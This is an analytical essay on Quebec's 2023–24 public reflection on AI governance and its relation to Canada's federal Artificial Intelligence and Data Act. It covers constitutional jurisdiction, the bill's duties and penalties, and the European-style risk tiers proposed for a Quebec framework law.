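# Quebec's 2023–24 public reflection on AI governance and Canada's federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

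## The Quebec reflection and the federal bill

In 2023 and 2024, the governments of Canada and Quebec were both working on rules for artificial intelligence. The federal government had a bill before Parliament, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Quebec, a province with a large AI research community, had no bill, but its government asked an advisory body, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Conseil), to lead a public reflection on how the province should govern AI. The Conseil's final report, *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), came out on 5 February 2024 and called for a Quebec statute on AI. Parliament was still studying AIDA at the time and never passed it. Canada's constitution divides lawmaking between Parliament and the provinces but doesn't explicitly assign AI to either, so both governments had some claim to regulate it.

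### The Conseil and its mandate

The Quebec government set up the Conseil to promote innovation in companies and society. Luc Sirois, Quebec's chief innovator, runs it. When it announced the reflection, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) described its ordinary work as advising the government on innovation strategy, steering companies towards expertise and funding, and measuring innovation across the province. It is not a regulator, and in January 2023 it had taken in Forum IA Québec, an organisation for the province's AI sector. The growth of the AI industry was therefore among the ordinary concerns of the body that would recommend how to regulate AI, which is relevant to its report's argument that regulation and innovation go together.

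The mandate grew out of a non-partisan meeting on 12 April 2023 between AI experts and elected members from several parties. Pierre Fitzgibbon, then Quebec's economy minister, made it official on 27 April. In *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), his office, the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie, announced that recommendations could follow that autumn. Fitzgibbon said the government would decide the next steps after the consultation, but did not promise a law.

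The Conseil and the ministry chose six themes:

- the governance framework for AI
- investment in research and the private sector
- the state's own use of AI
- work and employment
- other effects on society, including democracy, the environment and culture
- Quebec's role in international governance

Fifteen co-leads from universities, public bodies, unions and the AI sector ran the groups. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024) describes the method. The Conseil and the co-leads chose about 250 participants for their technical or social expertise and held more than 25 meetings and workshops between May and October 2023. Staff also prepared five background papers, including a survey of the law that already applied to AI in Quebec, and met more than a dozen ministries to learn what work was under way in the government.

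Anyone outside the invited groups could answer a public questionnaire from 8 June to 14 July 2023. It drew 422 complete and valid contributions from individuals and organisations. Because respondents chose to take part, their answers record what interested Quebecers thought but are a poor guide to opinion across the province.

The public forum took place on 2 November 2023 at the Centre Mont-Royal. It opened with a fable written by ChatGPT in the style of La Fontaine, in which an owl argues for rules and a fox argues for leaving technology alone. Speakers then presented the preliminary recommendations theme by theme and took questions. The Conseil's activity report counts nearly 1,500 people registered, about 250 of them in the room, but its introduction gives the number brought together as more than 1,500. The figure of nearly 1,500 registrations is safer.

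### What the final report asked for

The Conseil missed its autumn target and handed the report to the government in January 2024. The report became public on 5 February. Later that month, the government announced a first measure in response, concerning a public register of the AI systems used in the administration (Gouvernement du Québec, 2024). BLG's *Ready for AI* (2024), a law firm's note for English-speaking readers, lists 12 main recommendations and 25 complementary ones. They range from schools and labour law to computing power and cultural data. Three of the main recommendations deal with making AI law.

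The first main recommendation in *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024) is to start work without delay on a framework law specifically to govern the development and deployment of AI in society. (Page 11 mistakenly gives the number 1 to recommendation 3, on modernising labour law; the summary, recommendation box and annex all give it to the framework law.) A framework law, *loi-cadre* in French, sets principles and powers and leaves the detailed rules to regulations and to the regulators of particular sectors. The Conseil wanted this one to grade obligations by the severity of the risk. There was strong consensus on transparency as a principle, and the summary suggests how it might be written into law, as a right for every person to know when they are dealing with an AI system while receiving a service from a public body or a company.

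The Conseil recommended starting work, but it attached no draft bill, set no date for adoption, and left the choice of principles to a wider discussion with experts and the public.

Main recommendation 2 is to give an authority independent of the executive responsibility for applying the framework law and the power to recommend and draw up regulations under it. The authority could be a new body or an existing one. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy pictured it as a coordinator because Quebec already has regulators with expertise in their own fields, including the Autorité des marchés financiers for the financial sector and the Commission d'accès à l'information for privacy. A hospital's diagnostic software and a bank's credit model raise different problems, so those who supervise hospitals and banks would still do much of the oversight.

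Main recommendation 12 was the only one of the three with a deadline. The Conseil asked the government to create a transitional steering committee on AI governance within three months of receiving the report, which meant the spring of 2024. The committee would draw up an action plan with a timetable and a list of who would carry out each recommendation. It would bring together, for a fixed term, AI experts, business and civil society representatives, civil servants and staff from the regulators. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy called it the "beta" version of the future authority. The committee mattered because recommendation 1 had no timetable, and the committee was meant to set one.

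### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

François-Philippe Champagne, the federal minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced AIDA in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022 as part of a larger bill, Bill C-27. *Bill C-27*, the Library of Parliament's summary (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), describes the bill's three parts. Part 1 was a new privacy statute for the private sector, and Part 2 created a tribunal to hear privacy cases. Both largely repeated an earlier bill that had died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. Part 3 was AIDA, which was new and was Canada's first attempt at a general AI law.

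The Act applied to the private sector, and to AI systems in international and interprovincial trade. Its main duties fell on whoever designed or developed a "high-impact system" or made it available for use. The bill as tabled did not define "high impact" and left the federal cabinet to set the criteria later by regulation.

Suppose a company sold recruitment software across provincial borders and the regulations treated hiring as high-impact. The company would first have to assess its product against the criteria and record its reasons. It would then have to take measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or "biased output", and check that those measures worked. It would also have to publish a plain-language description of what the software did, how people used it and what the company had done about the risks. If use of the software caused material harm, or was likely to,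 the company would have to notify the minister as soon as feasible.

Two definitions set the scope of these duties. Harm meant physical or psychological injury, property damage, or financial loss suffered by an individual. Biased output meant output that treated a person worse, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. The bill also left "material harm", the trigger for notifying the minister, to be defined by regulation.

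Enforcement belonged to the minister, who could:

- demand a company's records
- order an audit at the company's expense, on reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules
- order the company to fix whatever the audit turned up
- order it to stop using a high-impact system, on reasonable grounds to believe that the system posed a serious risk of imminent harm

Once the minister filed such an order in the Federal Court, it had the force of a court order. The minister could also name a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and delegate any of these powers to them, except the power to make regulations. This differed greatly from the Conseil's second recommendation, because the commissioner would have been the minister's delegate and the minister could have left the post empty.

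The penalties came in two tiers, with a system of administrative fines to follow by regulation.

| Offence | Company, on indictment (the more serious procedure) | Company, on summary conviction | Heaviest penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the duties above, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | Up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | Up to C$5 million or 2% | A fine at the court's discretion |
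| Building or using AI with personal data known to come from a crime; knowingly or recklessly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, which then does; releasing one to defraud the public, causing substantial loss | Up to C$25 million or 5% | Up to C$20 million or 4% | Five years less a day in prison, a fine at the court's discretion, or both |

For large companies, the percentages determined the maximum fine. In the first tier, 3% of global revenue exceeds C$10 million once revenue passes about C$333 million, so a firm with C$10 billion in revenue would have faced a maximum of C$300 million. A company could have avoided conviction on the first tier by showing that it had taken due care to prevent the offence.

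The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the official record of Bill C-27, shows that second-reading debates were spread over almost six months. They ended on 24 April 2023 with two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, that sent the bill to committee. Fitzgibbon gave the Conseil its mandate three days later.

The Commons industry committee held its first meeting on the bill on 26 September 2023. Within days, Champagne had written to the committee offering amendments that would name the high-impact uses, as Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications*. These uses included health care, policing, employment decisions, and the algorithms behind search and content moderation. Businesses and digital rights groups had complained that the bill was too vague, since the government planned to spend two years after its passage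 writing the regulations that would define what it covered. On 28 November, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee the full text of the amendments, which covered high-impact systems, alignment with other countries, the duties of different firms along the AI supply chain, general-purpose systems, and a stronger role for the commissioner.

### Two processes on one calendar

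The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021. In a speech on 7 March 2023, recorded on openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament quoted an analysis comparing it with AIDA. According to the analysis, both varied their rules by level of risk, but the European text was much more prescriptive. In September 2023, Canada's federal government published a code of conduct for advanced generative AI, but it was voluntary and so no substitute for a statute. Companies that signed it agreed, among other things, to manage risks and assess their systems for fairness.

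| Date | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | EU | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 16 June 2022 | Ottawa | Champagne introduces Bill C-27, with AIDA as Part 3 |
| 24 April 2023 | Ottawa | The Commons sends C-27 to committee |
| 27 April 2023 | Quebec | Fitzgibbon gives the Conseil its mandate |
| September 2023 | Ottawa | The government publishes the voluntary code; committee study of C-27 begins |
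| 2 November 2023 | Quebec | The Conseil holds its public forum |
| 28 November 2023 | Ottawa | Champagne sends the committee the text of his AIDA amendments |
| January 2024 | Quebec | The Conseil hands in *Prêt pour l'IA* |
| February 2024 | EU | The 27 member states endorse the AI Act unanimously |
| 5 February 2024 | Quebec | *Prêt pour l'IA* becomes public |
| 26 September 2024 | Ottawa | The committee holds its last meeting on C-27 |

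The Conseil was thus writing about two laws that did not yet exist. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy acknowledged this in a box on what other governments were doing. They wrote that C-27, presented eighteen months earlier, could lead to Canada's first AI law, and that the European Parliament was trying to finish negotiations by the end of 2023. C-27 was presented in June 2022, so the passage must date from about December 2023. The European process had advanced by the time the passage was published. Obvia (2024), a Quebec research observatory on the social effects of AI, described the member states' vote of February 2024 as the adoption of the European Act, though the final votes in Brussels and Strasbourg came later that year.

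The Conseil's working group on governance examined C-27 more closely than the final report does. It finished its own report at the end of October 2023, after Champagne had promised amendments but about four weeks before the committee could read them. The group's detailed comments on AIDA therefore concern the bill as tabled.

On 5 February 2024, the day the Conseil released its report, the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appeared before the Commons committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he asked that developers be required to register systems above a threshold of computing power, set at first to match the American one. The bill had no such threshold. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy had closed their report with Bengio's argument that progress in AI, safety and democratic participation are compatible. His appearance came at the eighteenth of the committee's 34 meetings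 on the bill. The committee never sent C-27 back to the House, and the bill died in January 2025.

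## Whether Ottawa or Quebec may regulate AI

The Constitution Act, 1867 divides lawmaking by subject. Section 91 lists Parliament's subjects, including banking, lighthouses and criminal law, and section 92 lists the provinces', including hospitals, municipalities and "property and civil rights". AI is on neither list. When someone challenges a law, judges first decide what it is mainly about and then look for a listed power that covers it. A federal AI law about products crossing borders and a Quebec AI law about contracts between Quebecers could therefore both be valid, even if they governed the same software.

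The Conseil's legal argument starts from this point. Anne-Sophie Hulin, a law professor at the Université de Sherbrooke, and Sophie Larivière-Mantha, president of Quebec's order of engineers, set it out in the working group's report, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle*:

1. The Constitution does not assign AI exclusively to either level, just as it does not assign the environment.
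2. Parliament can reach AI through its power over international and interprovincial trade, in section 91(2). AIDA relied on that power.
3. Quebec can reach AI through its exclusive powers over property and civil rights and over local or private matters.
4. Both can therefore legislate, as long as each ties its law to its own powers.

The third step is the most secure. Provincial power over property and civil rights covers contracts, civil liability, consumer protection and most employment, and Quebec's statutes in those fields already bind people who build or use AI. *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a background survey by the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, lists the province's consumer protection and labour standards laws among them. It also reports that no court had yet confirmed how these general laws apply to an AI system. Their effect on AI is therefore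 uncertain, although Quebec clearly has the power to pass them.

Hulin and Larivière-Mantha concluded that the open question was how to coordinate federal and Quebec rules, since two sets of rules could fragment the market. Their conclusion is right only if the federal power in the second step has limits and Parliament has no broader power to rely on.

### Pelletier's argument for shared jurisdiction

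Benoît Pelletier discussed both points in the magazine *Policy Options* on 27 September 2023. Pelletier, who died in 2024, taught law at the University of Ottawa and had been Quebec's minister for relations with the rest of Canada. The working group consulted him, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy cite only him on the constitutional question in *Prêt pour l'IA*. The article and the Conseil's two reports are therefore not three independent opinions, although the working group also consulted other law professors.

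Pelletier began with a 1937 ruling in which Lord Atkin compared federal and provincial powers to a ship's "watertight compartments". The judges struck down federal labour laws that carried out international conventions, because Parliament does not gain power over a provincial subject when Canada signs a treaty about it. The same would hold for a treaty on AI.

The Supreme Court of Canada has since accepted much more overlap. Under the doctrine of double aspect, both levels of government can regulate the same subject if each does so for a purpose within its own powers. Pelletier thought AI especially suited to this treatment and compared it with health care and the environment. In health care, for example, Health Canada already reviews medical devices that contain AI before they go on sale, and Quebec runs the hospitals that buy them. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry pointed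 to Health Canada's review when he left these devices out of AIDA's proposed high-impact classes. Pelletier included criminal law as well as trade among the federal powers that apply to AI, which is a wider account than the working group's.

Pelletier then rejected two arguments that would give Ottawa the whole subject. The first relies on Parliament's residual power to make laws for "peace, order and good government" on matters that the Constitution does not give to the provinces. Someone could argue that AI must fall under this power because it was unknown in 1867. Pelletier answered that AI is not a new matter in the constitutional sense, but an aggregate of matters that already belong to one level of government or the other, such as hiring, lending, policing and trade. He argued that if every new technology went to Ottawa by default, the provinces would lose their say over the modern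 world.

The other argument rests on the "national concern" branch of the same power, which covers matters affecting Canada as a whole. The Supreme Court requires such a matter to have "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility", and considers whether the provinces would be unable to deal with it themselves. Pelletier thought AI failed the first requirement, and he found it difficult to see how Ottawa could show that the provinces were unable to deal with AI.

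Pelletier considered Bill C-27 valid under the federal powers over trade and commerce and criminal law, but "very timid" on AI. Because the bill intruded little on provincial jurisdiction, it was easier to defend in court and left the provinces plenty of room. He added that Ottawa could one day also use its spending power to support its work on AI, since the Supreme Court treats that power as independent of the division of powers.

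His article is weaker on what shared jurisdiction requires governments to do. He wrote that they have "no choice but to work together" and quoted a 2015 Supreme Court judgment on the flexible modern view of federalism. But Quebec lost that case, 5 to 4, when it tried to get the federal long-gun registry's data before Ottawa destroyed it. The majority held that cooperative federalism does not limit what Parliament can validly do. Both governments may therefore legislate in the same area, and neither has to consult the other first.

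Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also say Pelletier believes that Quebec can and *must* fully occupy the field. In the English version of his article, he made a weaker claim, that C-27 would leave the provinces all the space they needed to lead. Whether Quebec should use that space is a policy question that the division of powers does not settle.

### A system that never leaves Quebec

The Conseil's working group concluded from the limits on federal power that AIDA would probably not apply to a system developed, sold and used in Quebec. It cited the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion in the *Reference re Securities Act*.

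In that case, Ottawa wanted a single national regulator for stocks and bonds, a field the provinces had long supervised. The federal trade and commerce power has one branch for trade that crosses a provincial or national border and another for trade that affects the country as a whole, and Ottawa relied on the second. The judges unanimously advised that the bill exceeded this power because it would have governed the day-to-day securities business inside each province. They accepted that Parliament could act on narrower national problems, such as risks to the whole financial system. In 2018 the court approved a draft federal law aimed at those risks.

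AIDA's drafters relied on the first branch, so the 2011 opinion does not directly decide the AI case. But it shows why they would have been careful, since a federal law setting standards for every AI product in Canada, including those sold only within one province, would have been more like the failed securities bill.

The working group's conclusion follows more directly from AIDA's own wording. As tabled, the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) made a person responsible for an AI system only if they designed it, developed it, made it available or managed it "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce". A Quebec City company that built software to rank job applicants, and sold it only to Quebec employers for use on applicants there, would have done none of this across a border. It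 would therefore have had no federal duty to assess the software, reduce its risks or publish a description of it.

If the company then sold one copy to an employer in Ottawa, Ontario, it would have been making the system available in interprovincial trade. It would have had to assess whether the system was high-impact and, if so, carry out the remaining duties. Those duties concerned the risks of "the system", with no exception for copies used in the company's own province, so after the Ontario sale they would probably have protected applicants in Quebec as well. Quebec's own laws would have continued to apply there.

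The minister's amendments of November 2023 would have kept the border test but moved it. Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, marked up the bill to show the changes. A new section 5.1 limited this part of the Act to three things:

- systems made available in international or interprovincial trade
- the management of systems used in such trade
- machine learning models made available in such trade

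According to the minister's guide to the amendments, a company would not have had to show compliance during research and development. Under this version, the company that sold to Ontario would still have had duties as a seller. A Quebec employer that ran the software only on local applicants would probably have had none, because it was not managing a system used in interprovincial trade.

The third item on the list matters because few AI products are entirely local. If the Quebec City company had built its software on a model from California, the model's supplier would have been trading internationally. AIDA could then have applied to the supplier but not to the company that turned the model into a hiring tool. AIDA could have affected public services indirectly in the same way. According to the minister's guide, it would apply to high-impact systems sold across borders for use by police,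 courts or health authorities. A Toronto company selling triage software to a Montreal hospital would therefore have had federal duties, although hospitals fall under provincial jurisdiction.

### The offences that needed no border

AIDA's second purpose, besides regulating trade, was to prohibit conduct that may seriously harm people. The border test appeared in section 5, among definitions that applied only to Part 1 of the Act. The general offences came later, in sections 38 and 39.

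These offences carried the heavier penalties. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, lists the elements of the serious-harm offence, and none involves trade between provinces. Nor does the offence of using illegally obtained personal information, as a legal summary on Mondaq describes it.

If a company that sold only in Quebec had released software it knew was likely to cause serious injury, and someone had been injured, its managers could not have defended themselves by showing that every customer was in Quebec. The working group's inference is therefore right for AIDA's regulatory duties but not for the whole Act. The gap was still large, because these offences would have punished people after they had done something extreme, and would not have made an ordinary, careful company test its product for bias.

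The offences rest most naturally on Parliament's criminal law power, which applies inside every province. To use this power, Parliament must prohibit something, attach a penalty and aim at a recognised criminal law purpose, such as protecting health or safety. Fasken's *A Roadmap for AI Regulation in Canada* (2023), a law firm's guide, separates these "true criminal offences" from the regulatory offences that enforced the duties.

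Parliament's criminal law power can support more regulation than AIDA based on it. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld federal controls on toxic substances as criminal law, 5 to 4, after prosecutors charged Hydro-Québec with releasing chemicals into a Quebec river. In 2020 it upheld, again 5 to 4, a federal ban on making people take genetic tests as a condition of a contract. Quebec had challenged that ban as an intrusion on its control of contracts and insurance. The federal government could have tried to use the same power to regulate AI systems sold only in Quebec, by prohibiting specific dangerous uses. The narrow votes suggest that this would have been legally risky, and a complete licensing system for AI would have been harder to defend as criminal law.

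### Whether AI could become a national concern

Pelletier's article does not discuss the most important recent decision on national concern. In 2021, six of the Supreme Court's nine judges upheld the federal carbon-pricing law on that basis. The majority asked three questions:

- Is the matter of sufficient concern to Canada as a whole?
- Is it single, distinctive and indivisible?
- Is the effect on provincial powers acceptable?

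Under the second question, Ottawa had to show that the matter was specific and different in kind from provincial matters. Ottawa also had to show that the provinces could not deal with the matter, even together, and that one province's failure to act would have grave consequences for others.

Ottawa won largely because the majority defined the subject narrowly, as minimum national standards for pricing greenhouse gas emissions rather than "the environment" or all such emissions. A province that refused to price carbon could undo reductions made elsewhere, and the other provinces had no constitutional means to stop it.

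A lawyer for Ottawa could define an AI law in the same way. "Artificial intelligence" would fail for the reason Pelletier gave, since it covers everything from hiring software to restaurant bookings. "Minimum safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models" is much narrower, and Bengio's proposed threshold of computing power would help define it. If one province let a developer release a model that helped people carry out cyberattacks, the victims could be anywhere in Canada. Provincial inability is easier to see in this case, because other provinces could regulate use of the model on their own territory but could not make the developer test it before release.

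The national concern argument faces two good objections. First, in the carbon case the government relied on a long scientific record about one kind of harm, whereas a government defending an AI law would have to prove several kinds, some of which have not yet happened. Second, companies sell the most capable models across borders, so Parliament can already regulate most of them under its trade power. National concern would matter mainly for a powerful system that its developer kept in-house or sold in only one province. The narrow version of the argument is plausible, but no court has tested it, and AIDA did not depend on it.

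Even if Ottawa had succeeded, Quebec could still have regulated AI. The majority in the carbon case held that provinces could still put their own price on emissions. But Quebec would have faced a larger body of federal law that could override its own.

### When two valid laws conflict

Under the doctrine of federal paramountcy, a valid provincial law that conflicts with a valid federal one has no effect to the extent of the conflict. Courts find a conflict when a person cannot obey both laws at once or when the provincial law frustrates the purpose of the federal one.

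A provincial rule that is stricter than federal law does not usually conflict with it. In 2005 the Supreme Court upheld a Saskatchewan law that banned shops from displaying tobacco where minors could see it, although federal law allowed displays. The Court reasoned that shopkeepers could obey both laws by hiding the tobacco or keeping minors out.

The minister's amendments to AIDA would have required notice that a person was communicating with an AI system if that person could reasonably mistake it for a human. The Conseil proposed a broader right to know when one is dealing with AI, but a company could have obeyed both rules by giving notice every time. If a federal regulation had required companies to keep applicants' data for five years to check for bias, however, and a Quebec law had required them to destroy it after one, companies could not have obeyed both, and the federal rule would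 have prevailed.

Frustration of purpose is harder to predict. One of AIDA's purposes was to establish "common requirements, applicable across Canada", and a company facing stricter rules in Quebec could have argued that those rules defeated it. Quebec would have answered that common requirements are a minimum and that Parliament had not clearly promised companies anything more. The tobacco case supports Quebec's answer. That answer also fits Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy's definition of harmonisation, under which Quebec avoids contradicting federal rules but may go beyond them.

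Privacy law shows how two such regimes work in practice. The working group cited Quebec's 2021 privacy reform, known as Law 25, as proof that the province could legislate on AI. Quebec has had a privacy statute for private companies since 1994. Parliament passed its own in 2000, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, which also rests on the trade power. The two coexist mainly because the federal cabinet can exempt companies from the federal Act for what they do inside a province that has a "substantially similar" law. Cabinet did this for Quebec in 2003. The federal Act still governs banks, airlines and telecommunications companies there, and personal information that crosses the provincial border.

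Regulators have already applied federal and Quebec privacy law to the same AI company. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had broken privacy law by collecting images of people without their consent. Quebec's regulator later ordered the American company to stop collecting images in the province and to delete those it had. The federal commissioner could only make recommendations, so shared jurisdiction added an enforceable remedy.

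AIDA, however, gave cabinet no similar power to exempt companies in a province with an equivalent AI law. The law firm Dentons pointed out that the government's companion document to the bill did not explain how AIDA would work alongside provincial AI legislation. The minister could have shared information with some provincial regulators, and the amendments would have required cabinet to consider whether existing law already covered a use adequately before changing the list of high-impact uses. Neither measure would have spared a company selling in both Quebec and Ontario from having to comply with two AI laws.

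## What the Quebec law would add to AIDA and borrow from Europe

A Quebec AI law would leave companies selling in both Quebec and Ontario facing two AI laws, so it needed to do something that AIDA did not. The Conseil's working group argued that AIDA had defects a provincial law could partly fix, and that it left out many of those who build and use AI.

### The working group's criticisms of AIDA

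In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's working group report, Hulin and Larivière-Mantha credited Bill C-27 with starting the legal debate in Canada and with basing its rules on risk. They then made four criticisms of the bill as tabled:

- It did not define high-impact systems.
- It left much of its substance to regulations that the federal cabinet alone would write.
- It set no deadline for the regulations and did not oblige cabinet to make any, so the regime could have stayed unfinished for good.
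- It gave the minister wide discretion, including over emergency shutdowns, which made the law hard for companies to predict.

The amendments of November 2023 largely answered the first criticism. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry proposed a schedule of seven high-impact uses:

- employment decisions
- decisions on whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order
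- identifying people from biometric data without their consent, or using such data to judge their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking content on search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them
- police work

A company could have checked its product against this list, although cabinet could still have changed the list by regulation. The minister had promised the change before the working group finished its report, so the group might have anticipated it.

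The second criticism still largely applied after the amendments. They put more duties in the statute itself, including tests before launch and a written accountability framework. But developers of general-purpose systems would have had to meet nine requirements before launch, and in the text marked up by Austin and colleagues, eight of the nine refer to regulations that cabinet had yet to write.

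The amendments did not address the third criticism. The minister's guide to the amendments describes several powers to make regulations but no deadline for using them. Companies with systems already on the market would have had until "the day prescribed by regulation" to comply, so they would have had no deadline until cabinet set one.

The amendments would have limited the minister's discretion in some ways and expanded it in others. The AI and Data Commissioner would have taken over investigations, with powers to enter business premises and test systems. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse in writing. But the minister would have kept the power to order corrections and shutdowns, and the emergency shutdown power would have been extended to general-purpose systems. The commissioner would also have remained inside the ministry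 that promotes the industry. *Federal government proposes new law to regulate*, a note on the original bill by the law firm Blakes, contrasts this with the federal privacy commissioner, who is an independent agent of Parliament.

In their chapter on governance, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy compare the Quebec law with AIDA mainly on whom each would bind, which the amendments had barely changed. They mention neither the amendments nor the four criticisms.

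The criticism about regulations also applies to the working group's own plan, which would have left a large part of the rules to regulations so that the risk classes could keep up with the technology. The group proposed no deadline for the first Quebec regulations either. It disagreed with Ottawa mainly over who should write them, preferring an independent body that would have to consult the public, with periodic review by elected members. Such a body would be freer of a minister's economic priorities, but voters could not remove it as they can a government. Whether the Quebec model would be more democratic therefore depends on how much force the consultation and review would have.

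### Public bodies and private individuals

The Conseil wanted its framework law to bind public bodies, companies and individuals, whether they developed, distributed or used AI. The working group argued, as did Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, that this wider coverage would distinguish the law from AIDA and strengthen the case for passing it.

If a Montreal hospital had bought software from a Toronto company to decide which emergency patients see a doctor first, the company would have had federal duties but the hospital probably would not, because treating patients in a public hospital is not international or interprovincial trade.

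This gap matters because sellers and operators deal with different problems. Under the amendments, a seller would have had to test the software before launch, while an operator would have had to keep testing its safeguards, have people oversee it, collect users' feedback and stop it if it caused serious harm. If the software misjudged patients who described their pain in French, hospital staff would be the first to see the problem, but AIDA would not have required the hospital to look for it. If the hospital had built the software for its own use, there would have been no seller, so nobody would have had AIDA's ordinary duties.

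The working group wrote that AIDA excluded provincial as well as federal public organisations, which slightly overstated the exclusion. Section 3 exempted federal institutions, but it exempted provincial bodies only if a cabinet regulation named the people responsible for them. A Quebec public body that sold AI software to customers in Ontario could therefore have come under AIDA.

Quebec's own law does not fully cover the hospital either. The group pointed out that the province's privacy reform protects people only from decisions that are entirely automated. If a nurse looked at the software's ranking and confirmed it, the decision could fall outside that rule.

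The hospital case is therefore a good argument for new rules on public bodies, but a weaker one for a single law that also covers the private sector, because a government has simpler ways to bind its own institutions. Ottawa does this through a directive on automated decisions in federal departments, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy recommended a broader Quebec equivalent.

A private individual in Sherbrooke might use an app to put his neighbour's face and voice into a fake video, then post it. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry proposed that developers of such tools make their best efforts to ensure that people could recognise the output as AI-generated, if necessary with free software. The person who made the video would have had no such duty. AIDA's serious-harm offence would not have applied to him either, because it covered releasing a harmful AI system, not a video made with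 one.

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy state in a footnote that AIDA concerned neither public bodies nor individuals. The claim about individuals is roughly right for private users like this man, but wrong for the bill as a whole. AIDA's duties fell on any "person", which in Canadian statutes includes human beings. A freelance programmer who sold hiring software across a provincial border would have had these duties, and the bill's penalties for individuals included prison.

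It is also less clear that Quebec needed an AI law to deal with the man in Sherbrooke. The Civil Code already treats using someone's image or voice as an invasion of privacy unless the purpose is to legitimately inform the public, so the neighbour could sue. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggested mandatory disclosure of AI-generated content, but a person who wants to deceive would probably ignore it. The EU AI Act does not bind people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Conseil would have gone further than its European model here, but it did not specify what private users would have to do.

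The working group's proposals for victims would have added more. AIDA let the government prosecute and fine companies but gave victims no new right to sue. The working group wanted a broad right to object to AI systems, even for people not directly affected, and rules of evidence that favoured citizens. For example, if a company's software rejected a job applicant, the company might have to prove that the software had not discriminated, because the applicant could not see how it worked. The working group also wanted the law to cover harm to groups, including those that discrimination law does not list. AIDA's definitions of harm and biased output did not cover collective harm or unlisted groups.

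### Duplication and harmonisation

Members of the working group expected objections that a Quebec law would duplicate C-27. They agreed the concern deserved attention, but several thought better public protection and legal certainty would outweigh the drawbacks. They added that only a statute could be democratic, general and binding, unlike technical standards or ethical principles.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because it explains why a statute is better than voluntary standards but not why two statutes are better than one. A second law could reduce legal certainty for a company selling in several provinces. The group itself had reported that many small Quebec companies were struggling with the 2021 privacy reform, and some of its experts warned that federal and provincial regulators could overlap. The coverage argument is a better answer, because Quebec rules for a hospital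 that AIDA did not bind would not duplicate federal ones.

The Conseil relied on harmonisation for companies that both laws would bind. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy distinguished harmonisation from uniformity, and hoped that Quebec could avoid excessive fragmentation and trade barriers that would make it less competitive by going beyond Canadian and international norms without contradicting them.

This definition of harmonisation does more to prevent legal conflict than market fragmentation. Suppose a company with 20 employees sells hiring software in Quebec and Ontario. If Quebec accepted the company's federal risk assessment and required only an extra test of how the software handled French, the added cost would be modest. If Quebec used its own risk classes, forms and register, the company would have to do much of the work twice. Both approaches would count as harmonisation because they go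 beyond federal law without contradicting it, but the second would still fragment the market.

The working group proposed limiting this cost with a rule from the European bill. Regulators would presume that a company complied with the law if it met a recognised technical standard. One certificate could then satisfy several governments. But the group would have allowed the presumption only for standards at least as demanding as the Quebec law, so the further Quebec went beyond international norms, the fewer international certificates would qualify. Quebec could reduce this problem by going further only where it had a specific reason, such as the French language, and accepting international standards for the rest.

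### The European model

The working group considered the EU's proposal the most promising model at the time. It liked the proposal's graduated treatment of risk, its mix of general principles and sector-specific rules, its combination of binding duties and voluntary certification, and its link to wider rules on data. The group also expected the European law to influence the world market and thought that following it would therefore help Quebec exporters.

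The group nevertheless rejected copying the text, because it wanted a law suited to Quebec and did not want to rule out good ideas from elsewhere. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, for instance, pointed to the American government's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which starts from the protections people need rather than the risks of the technology.

Neither report explains in detail which European rules would suit Quebec badly. The group's description of the economy suggests one reason for caution, since Quebec's AI companies are mostly small and so is its market. A large foreign developer that disliked the rules would lose much less business by leaving Quebec than by leaving the EU.

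The main thing the Conseil borrowed was the EU's scale of risk. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggested four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The law would ban uses such as surveillance of a population, manipulation of children, and scoring citizens by their behaviour.
- **High risk:** Binding rules would apply to uses such as biometric identification in health care or aviation, and the management of infrastructure.
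- **Limited risk:** Organisations would have to meet minimum standards of transparency, for example by telling customers that they were talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal or no risk:** Restaurant booking tools and software that sorts products from an assembly line would need no special controls.

AIDA had no equivalent of the first tier. The notice rule in its amendments, which covered AI that people could mistake for a human, resembled the limited-risk tier.

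Classifying a system is the difficult part. The working group suggested asking whether a system affects one group disproportionately, whether people can avoid its results, whether there is an imbalance of power, and how hard its effects are to correct. Emergency triage raises concerns under most of these criteria, because patients cannot easily go elsewhere and a long wait can cause permanent harm.

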